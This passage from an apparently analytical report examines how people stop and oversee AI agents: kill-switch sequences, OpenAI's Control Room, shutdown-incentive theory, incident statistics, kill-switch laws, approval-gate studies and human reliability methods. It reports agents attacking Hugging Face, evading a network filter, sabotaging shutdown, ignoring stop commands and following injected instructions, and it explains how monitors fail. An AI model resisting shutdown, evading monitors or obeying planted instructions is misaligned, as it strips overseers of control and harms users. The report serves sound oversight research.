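| Network connection | The agent can no longer reach outside services | The agent can still change local files | The company or its cloud provider |
| Processors or electricity | Everything on that equipment stops | Copies on other equipment keep running, and the power cut may corrupt logs | The data centre or the electricity supplier |

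None of these stops can recall an email or reverse a payment. An agent may also have handed work to other agents, which keep running after it is stopped. In OpenAI's July incident, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face through a shared software repository, so Perez adds the channel between agents as another place to intervene. Hugging Face halted the intrusion itself without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

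Stopping the invoice agent therefore needs a sequence, much as stopping a chemical plant does:

1. Revoke the bank credential, so that no new payment can leave.
2. Ask the bank to hold any payment it has accepted but not yet completed.
3. Switch off the schedules and incoming messages that could start the agent again.
4. Stop the agent's program and its access to the model.
5. Save the logs and a list of unfinished work before anyone shuts down the server.
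6. Compare the company's accounts with the bank's records before restarting.

People can easily forget the third step, deactivating the trigger. Documentation from ServiceNow, a business software company, treats this as a separate task from stopping an agent's current run. An administrator who only stops the run may find the agent running again when the next invoice arrives.

Stopping software involves a similar choice between category 0 and category 1. If someone cuts off an agent after it has sent a payment but before it has marked the invoice as paid, the next run might pay the invoice again. Letting the agent finish its current task avoids this, but gives a compromised agent time to do more harm. It is better to cut off the agent at once and have a separate, trusted program record or cancel the unfinished work.

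The company also has to decide who may stop the agent. In a case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A strict identity check would have prevented this, but it can also shut out the person closest to the danger. Perez imagines an agent that lets an oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. Pausing the invoice agent does little harm, so any employee could be allowed to do it, while only a few could restart the agent or delete its files.

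### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has a central system for stopping the models in its own research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company announced it on 9 November 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

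*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI stops research jobs, such as training runs and tests, while they are running. Control Room gives each job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request, and within 35 seconds the engines start refusing the job's requests. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of data that helps the system handle a very large number of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

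Researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, so OpenAI put the stop in the inference engines, which are more uniform. A job with faulty code cannot skip the check. If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. Like other de-energise-to-trip designs, this one has the drawback of spurious stops, since an outage of Control Room halts every research job that needs a model. Control Room does not cover OpenAI's public products, but the company has other ways to take those models down.

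At one payment every six seconds, the invoice agent could make up to six more payments in 35 seconds, worth about $12,000 on average. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's program may keep running after Control Room cuts off its model. The agent could therefore make more payments if its program had already received a batch of payment requests from the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

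The 35 seconds also exclude the time to notice a problem and decide how to respond. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident from September in which an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work as expected, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. In that time, the invoice agent could have made 1,500 payments worth $3 million.

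A deadline for deciding whether to stop can help. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The default is therefore to stop when people are unsure, although this depends on staff following the rule. The monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Stopping a system is easier to justify when the stop is easy to reverse. For agents that work for long periods, OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alert was false. Such a pause is much less disruptive than ending a long run and losing its progress.

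### Whether an agent can learn to accept a stop

An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid being stopped, because it usually cannot reach the goal once it is off. Researchers have studied whether training or a different goal can remove this reason.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong examined reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They asked which learners people could interrupt repeatedly without teaching them to avoid or seek interruptions. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for a job outdoors and 6 for one indoors. Because of rain, people send it back inside on half of its outdoor trips, and it earns nothing on those.

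Two common methods learn different things from this. Both estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows:

Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + max Q(s′, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and Q is the estimated value of an action in that situation. The full formulas also give less weight to later rewards. Sarsa uses a′, the action the robot actually takes next, even if people forced it to. Its estimate for going outdoors is therefore half of 10, or 5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the robot got to take it. Its estimate for going outdoors is 10, so the robot keeps going out as if nobody had interrupted it.

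Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible in this sense. The proof applies to long-run behavior, provided that people sometimes let the learner act without interruption. It does not cover an agent that understands what an off switch does and plans around it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) addresses that kind of agent. In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. If U is the action's value to the person, acting is worth the average of U and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly allows the action only when U is positive, so letting the person decide is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is never less than the value of acting or switching off.

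Suppose paying an invoice early saves the company $200 if the invoice is genuine and costs it $2,000 if the invoice is false. If the agent is 95% sure that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth 0.95 × $200 − 0.05 × $2,000 = $90. Letting a perfect reviewer decide is worth 0.95 × $200 = $190, so an agent whose objective matches the company's will wait.

The agent loses this reason if it becomes certain, because waiting and paying are then both worth $200. It also loses it if the reviewer makes too many mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 60% of genuine invoices, waiting is worth at most $76, so the agent does better by paying without asking. An agent that is wrongly certain or underestimates its reviewers would also resist being stopped, which is when people most need to stop it.

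Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) shows how hard it is to fully remove a system's incentive to interfere with its own shutdown. It proves three theorems showing that agents whose preferences meet conditions that seem reasonable will often try to prevent someone from pressing the shutdown button, or get someone to press it, even to their own detriment.

An agent can have an incentive to interfere with its own shutdown button. Suppose it values finishing its work at 100 points and being shut down at 0, and expects a 10% chance of shutdown. Blocking the button raises its expected score from 90 to 100, so it would block the button if doing so lost it fewer than 10 points. If shutdown were worth 120 points, it would try to get someone to press the button instead.

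An agent designed to value shutdown exactly as much as finishing its work can still prefer to keep running. If it is indifferent between shutdown and paying 100 invoices, and prefers paying 101 invoices to paying 100, it must also prefer paying 101 to shutdown. Thornley also found that the more an agent cares about later results, the more it will give up to control the shutdown button. This patience and the ability to tell better results from worse ones are also part of what makes an agent useful.

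One way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown is to give it incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between being shut down early and continuing to run. Perez describes two other approaches. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that a shutdown command would have to take absolute priority over every other goal, because a large enough reward could outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying. Conitzer proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak agent could not achieve this and would do useful work instead, while one powerful enough to escape its limits would shut itself down. This protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

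These proposals require developers to give a model exact preferences, which current training methods cannot guarantee. In controlled experiments, models from several companies have sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

An agent can also ignore a stop command for reasons other than self-preservation. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. AI Productivity, a technology website, reports that an agent began deleting emails belonging to Meta's AI safety director, who sent three increasingly urgent stop commands from a phone. The agent carried on until the director reached the computer and ended the program by hand.

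A stop should therefore work without the agent's cooperation. Revoking the invoice agent's bank credential works this way, because the bank will then reject the next payment whatever the model writes. The person who revokes it has to use an account or device that the agent cannot reach.

The same reasoning has led some engineers to propose shutdown mechanisms in the hardware. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports a 2025 speech in which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued that kill switches must be built into the hardware because safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware is secure. Other researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless an authority regularly renews a digital licence. Withholding the licence would stop agents that software controls had missed, but it would also stop every other job on those processors.

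### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, for cases where a system was stopped. An AI system was a central cause of 1,213 of 1,400 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| Its developer or operator withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it to stop | 58 |
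| A court ordered it to stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Nothing stopped the system in 80% of the incidents. Institutions stopped it in most of the other 241, and a technical cutoff did so in only 13% of them. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, after it began to produce racist posts, and the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

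The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail. The database contains only publicly reported cases, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. Some of the harms were also instantaneous. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as an incident with no stop, although stopping the system after the car hit a lorry could not have prevented the harm.

Perez also asked what would have made a stop possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, someone could have used an existing way to stop the system. In another 506, no one had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop, and in the remaining 126, the technology to stop the system was missing.

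These results are less reliable than the counts of actual stops. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, coded every incident separately. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements with rules fixed in advance and personally decided the hard cases. A check of 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed led to five corrections. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends heavily on one coding rule, which classed deepfakes and other harmful content spread through platforms as a legal problem. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would call many of these gaps technical.

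The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own. Among 35 such cases in which a stop was possible but missing, 30 lacked the technology to stop the system. Most of those involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about systems like the invoice agent. Perez found two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

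### Legal kill switches

Few laws give anyone the power to stop a running AI system. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those cover a system in operation. The three are the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure on high-risk systems, and laws in South Korea and Vietnam. In the United States, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

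US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers above certain levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. According to Lieu's office, the Department of Homeland Security could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The House referred the bill to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure, and it had not become law by early October.

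Two California bills also failed. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version under their control. The PAUSE Act of 2026, which the legislature did not enact, covered companion chatbots. If a user showed signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

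Opponents of a broad kill switch can point to the services that depend on AI models. A stop can affect more users than the order covers. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a way of getting past the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass. Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

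This objection is strongest against a switch that can only turn everything off. SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials suspend one pattern of use while leaving the rest of the service running. If the government had been right that the bypass was dangerous, a narrow suspension like this would have suited the June case better.

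A narrow stop may not halt a capable agent that can find another route. The German broadcaster DW reports concerns that models may eventually learn to bypass a kill switch. The bill alone would not solve this, because a legal power to order a stop is useful only if the developer has built one that works. Perez therefore proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at each point where someone can halt an agent, along with emergency powers over the computing infrastructure.

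A government can order a broad stop without causing new harm, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. It let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. In November 2020, it lifted the order and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve a stopped model and its records, but it does not specify the sequence of its four measures. Officials would need to settle that sequence before an emergency for a model that hospitals or power companies rely on.

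## Human approval of individual actions

An approval gate acts before an action takes effect, whereas a stop acts on a system that is already doing something wrong. If the software enforces the wait properly, the gate's effectiveness depends on the decision to approve or reject the action. When a person makes that decision, its quality depends on what they can see, how much time they have and how closely they look.

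### What happens at the gate

Suppose the company makes its invoice agent wait for approval before every payment. The enforcement point stores the agent's request and shows it to a reviewer. A bare prompt such as "Pay Northgate Paper $1,850?" lets the reviewer judge only whether the payment sounds plausible. To recognise a false invoice, they need the invoice, the purchase order, the account number in the supplier register and any recent change to that account. The enforcement point should take these from the company's records rather than from the agent, because a fraudster may have misled the agent.

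Most approval gates only let the reviewer approve or reject an action. A better gate for payments, for example, also lets the reviewer correct the amount or pass the request to a colleague. If anything about the payment changes after approval, the gate must require approval again. Otherwise, the bank will make a payment the reviewer didn't approve. For this reason, the gate described in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient.

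A rejection can also be ambiguous. If a reviewer rejects a payment of $8,000, the agent may conclude that the amount was too high and submit two payments of $4,000. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about approval prompts. They recommend that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

The gate also needs a rule for when nobody answers. For the invoice agent, the safe choice is to hold the payment. If payments went ahead after an hour without a reply, a fraudster could send false invoices on a public holiday. Claude Code also takes the cautious option. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it ends the run if its automated check has blocked too many actions and no user is present to ask.

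### How many reviewers the agent needs

At full speed, the invoice agent proposes 600 payments an hour. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, an hour of payments takes five hours to review. Five reviewers would have to work without a pause to keep up, and any break would create a backlog they couldn't clear while the agent ran at full speed.

Thirty seconds is a realistic figure. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the prompt contained. At those speeds, the agent would need three to seven reviewers.

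Approving the company's normal load of 200 genuine invoices a day is much more manageable, taking one person 100 minutes. But that person can approve only 120 payments an hour, so the gate also limits the rate of payments, and the company gives up most of the speed it bought the agent for.

A reviewer who falls behind can catch up by checking payments less carefully. Nobody would notice at first, because the queue would shrink, suppliers would get paid, and the log would still have a reviewer's name beside every payment.

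### Why reviewers miss things

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's proposals even when they are wrong. It can affect the first decision of the day, whereas approval fatigue is a loss of attention that builds up as similar prompts repeat.

Both problems are worse when errors are rare. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is false. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of false invoices and wrongly questions 1% of genuine ones will raise about 11 objections per 1,000 invoices, about ten of them mistaken. Suppliers and colleagues will complain about those ten, while a false invoice that gets through may not come to light for months. The reviewer therefore has a constant incentive to object less.

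Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their survey respondents about permission prompts, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their own diligence. However, 77% looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to ration attention when risky requests look different from safe ones, but it doesn't help with a well-forged invoice, which looks like a real one.

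### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands among routine ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

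The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%). Claude Code's classifier, an automated check that can take the user's place, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout.

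Fatigue explains only part of this result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall in the detection rate from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects their habits rather than the length of the session.

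The automated check is a language model that reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also withholds any files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The model first makes a quick pass that blocks or allows each action and leans towards blocking. It then reasons more carefully about the actions it blocked. In tests before the August experiment, the quick pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, and the careful pass reduced this to 0.4%.

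The careful pass also let through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, the complete check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen the check, and the check's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

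Anthropic sells Claude Code, and an agent that interrupts its users less is easier to sell. The testers worked in a test environment, so dangerous commands did not threaten their own projects. Developers protecting their own work might well stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to stop more than six times as many as the testers did to match the automated check.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model reviewed them and found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems a business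 runs on.

### Yan's study of everyday tasks

People did much better in a study published the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

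One group approved or rejected every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the group made decisions | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on prompts and rules |
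|---|---|---|---|
| Participant approves each action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model refers some actions to the participant | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Participant writes rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan found that requiring human approval for each action blocked 20 percentage points more overreach than user-written rules did (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between the model's referrals and the rules was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the required actions went ahead in all three groups.

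The rules did badly mainly because they postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the overreach. They approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules. Yan could not establish why these participants approved more. Participants in all three groups felt equally in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

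Yan's definition of overreach also includes actions that many people would welcome. In the group that had to approve or reject every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Yan's study does not test whether people are better judges than an automated check. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so people made every decision about overreach in that group too. If the software had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all the overreach but also three required actions, including the user's ride to the airport.

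### What the two studies support

The two studies put people in very different situations.

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Professional testers | People outside the software industry |
| Task | Coding | Everyday errands |
| Wording of prompts | Technical commands | Plain language |
| Number of prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 at most |
| Bad actions | One per session, clearly dangerous | Seven of 18, mostly minor |
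| Alternative to human approval | A check that blocks actions by itself | User-written rules, or a model that refers actions to the user |
| Share of bad actions people stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

Any of the first five differences could account for much of the gap in the last row, and neither study can separate their effects. Anthropic's result is good evidence that people who approve a coding agent's commands one by one will miss most of the dangerous ones, and that a classifier can do much better on commands that are plainly dangerous. Yan's is good evidence that writing rules in advance protects people less than deciding case by case if most of the rules are set to "ask". But Yan's participants finished the study in about 11 minutes on average and saw at most 18 prompts, too few to show whether people would stay as alert over hundreds.

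A clerk who approves the invoice agent's payments would read plain language, as Yan's participants did. But the clerk would face 200 prompts a day and might go a week without seeing a false invoice. The company should therefore expect a detection rate well below 60% and measure it by planting false invoices.

### The case for requiring human oversight

Many laws and policies still require human oversight, partly because someone has to answer for what a system does. A company can question an employee about a payment, and a court can hold a person or company liable for it, but neither can hold a model responsible. People affected by a decision also need someone who can change it. If the agent refuses a supplier's genuine invoice, the supplier has to be able to reach a person who can pay it.

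Human approval is also useful in unforeseen cases. Suppose a flood closes a supplier's bank branch, and the supplier asks for payment to a different account. No rule covers this, and the request looks exactly like fraud. A reviewer can check whether it is real by phoning the supplier on a number the company already has.

These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they do not require a person to approve every action. Suppliers can challenge a refusal afterwards, and the agent can pay ordinary requests and refer unusual ones to a person. Putting a clerk's name on a payment also does little to establish responsibility if the clerk had only six seconds to consider it.

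The EU AI Act takes this broader view of oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The article requires approval of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

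None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

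Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Anthropic's experiment suggests why this gap matters, since a warning about automation bias would not have changed the number of prompts testers had to click through. The employer that uses a system, not its provider, usually decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

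Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide that oversight. The requirement therefore creates a false sense of security. It makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a person is supposedly checking it, and it lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithm causes.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The proposal would then undergo democratic review by the public, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

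The demand for evidence is the most useful part of this proposal, and it works just as well for a private company. Before the invoice agent went live, its owner would have to show that reviewers catch an acceptable share of planted false invoices at their normal working speed. Public approval suits a welfare agency better than a company's accounts department. A review before deployment can prevent a company from relying on a human check that has never worked, but it cannot catch a particular false invoice months later or predict how a model will behave after its provider updates it.

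### Approving plans instead of steps

Claude Code's users reject 3% of its requests to run individual commands, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the difference does not prove that they notice danger more often in plans. But they are clearly reading the plans, which arrive less often, explain what the agent is trying to do, and are easy to change before work begins.

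The invoice agent could present one payment plan each morning. Suppose 190 of the day's 200 invoices match an order and come from an established supplier, while the other ten involve a new supplier, a changed bank account or an unusual amount. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on every invoice needs 100 minutes. In the same time, they could approve the 190 as a group and spend about ten minutes on each of the other ten, long enough to phone the supplier.

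This works only if the company sorts the invoices correctly. A forged entry in the supplier register could put false invoices among the 190. The enforcement point also has to block any payment that is not in the approved plan. If the agent discovers something new halfway through, it has to submit a revised plan for approval. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task instead of once at the end.

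### Showing consequences and reversibility

Some harmful actions look harmless in an approval prompt, even to an attentive reviewer. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, and the prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

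Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
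| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer would see from the last prompt that the attachment came from the full invoice records and that the action would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts added a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the uncertainty range included zero. The organised version did no better on harms that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each of the fuller prompts.

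Better prompts also take longer to read. At full speed, the invoice agent would need about three reviewers with the short description and six with the consequence prompt. If the software that traces the file's origin makes a mistake, a confident statement of the consequence could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent, so each statement should link to the records behind it. Because half the requests in the experiment were harmful, the volunteers also had good reason to stay alert.

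The same tracing software can block actions without a reviewer. In 120 runs in which an attacker tried to misdirect one agent, the software cut the number of runs ending in an unauthorised action from 52 to six. The number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest that people should concentrate on cases where the software lacks the evidence to decide.

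Prompts should also tell reviewers whether they can undo an action. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents were less willing to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, so that routine work continues without a click.

Yan also proposes that software learn from repeated approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the software could offer a rule that allows messages to that person only. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Asking the user to confirm the new rule helps only if they read that prompt more carefully than the earlier ones.

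For the invoice agent, the company could ask its bank to hold each payment for a day before releasing it. A reviewer who became suspicious in the afternoon could then cancel a payment approved that morning. For an urgent payment that skips the hold, the prompt should state that the company may never get the money back.

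## Procedures and trained operators in aviation, nuclear power and industry

Airline pilots and reactor operators are far better prepared than people who click through an AI agent's approval prompts. They hold licences, rehearse emergencies in simulators and follow written procedures that engineers have revised over decades. Their record, which accident investigators have documented in detail, is a good guide to how well procedural oversight can work.

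### Estimating how often people fail

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person or crew will fail at a task. Nuclear engineers developed it so that risk assessments could cover operators as well as pumps and valves. An analyst splits a task into steps, gives each step a base error probability, adjusts it for the conditions and combines the results.

SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, uses two base probabilities of human error, 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for conditions such as time, stress, training and the quality of the procedures. For example, if a reactor operator has to recognise a leak and start a pump under high stress and with barely enough time, the analyst adjusts both probabilities for stress and time.

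| Part of the task | Base probability | Time | Stress | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the leak | 0.01 | × 10 | × 2 | 0.2 |
| Start the pump | 0.001 | × 10 | × 2 | 0.02 |

The operator would fail about 22% of the time. If the operator had plenty of time, the time factor would be 0.1 instead of 10, and the failure rate would drop to about 0.2%. The analyst's judgement of the available time can therefore, by itself, change the estimated failure rate a hundredfold.

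NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* compared predictions from methods like this with the performance of real crews. In a full-scale control room simulator in Halden, Norway, fourteen licensed crews dealt with a simulated burst steam generator tube and a simulated loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Analysts predicted how the crews would do without knowing the results.

The predictions were often far off. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the methods underestimated failures in one scenario and overestimated them in another. It puts the spread of results at close to "three digits", presumably a factor approaching 1,000. It attributes the differences between analysts to a lack of clear guidance, which left much to each analyst's knowledge and experience. The NRC later ran a second study in a US plant's simulator and reached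 largely the same conclusions.

Fourteen crews are also too few to check small probabilities. Even if none fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% (the usual 95% upper limit). A simulator study can show that a method is wrong if it predicts a 1% failure rate and half the crews fail, but it cannot confirm a prediction of 0.1%. Human reliability analysis is therefore more useful for finding the conditions that make a task harder than for estimating the exact risk.

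### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Suppose the company's invoice reviewer misses 20% of false invoices, and the company hires a second reviewer who is just as good. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%. But the two reviewers may see the same screen, trust the same supplier register and know each other's decisions, which would make them more likely to miss the same invoices.

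Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC, which set out an older method called THERP, has formulas for this dependence. The formulas use N, the chance that the second person would fail when working alone, to calculate the chance that this person fails after the first has failed.

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses an invoice the first one missed | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
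| None | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

With high dependence, the company pays for twice as much reviewing but still misses 12% of false invoices. Hiring a better second reviewer would not help much, because even one who never made a mistake when working alone would repeat half of the first reviewer's misses. The handbook's formulas rest on expert judgement rather than measurement, but they capture a real problem. They leave out the possibility that the first reviewer will check less carefully because someone else will look at the invoice afterwards.

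The company can reduce the dependence by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer and giving them a different source of information. For example, the second reviewer could phone the supplier instead of consulting the register again.

### Credit for responding to an alarm

Chemical plants often rely on operators to respond to alarms. To estimate the remaining risk, process-safety engineers multiply the frequency of a fault by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. They usually assume that the operator's response fails at least one time in 10, the same figure that NRC analysts used for a manual shutdown at Salem. If a tank's level controller fails once in 10 years, an alarm and a trained operator would reduce overflows to about one in 100 years.

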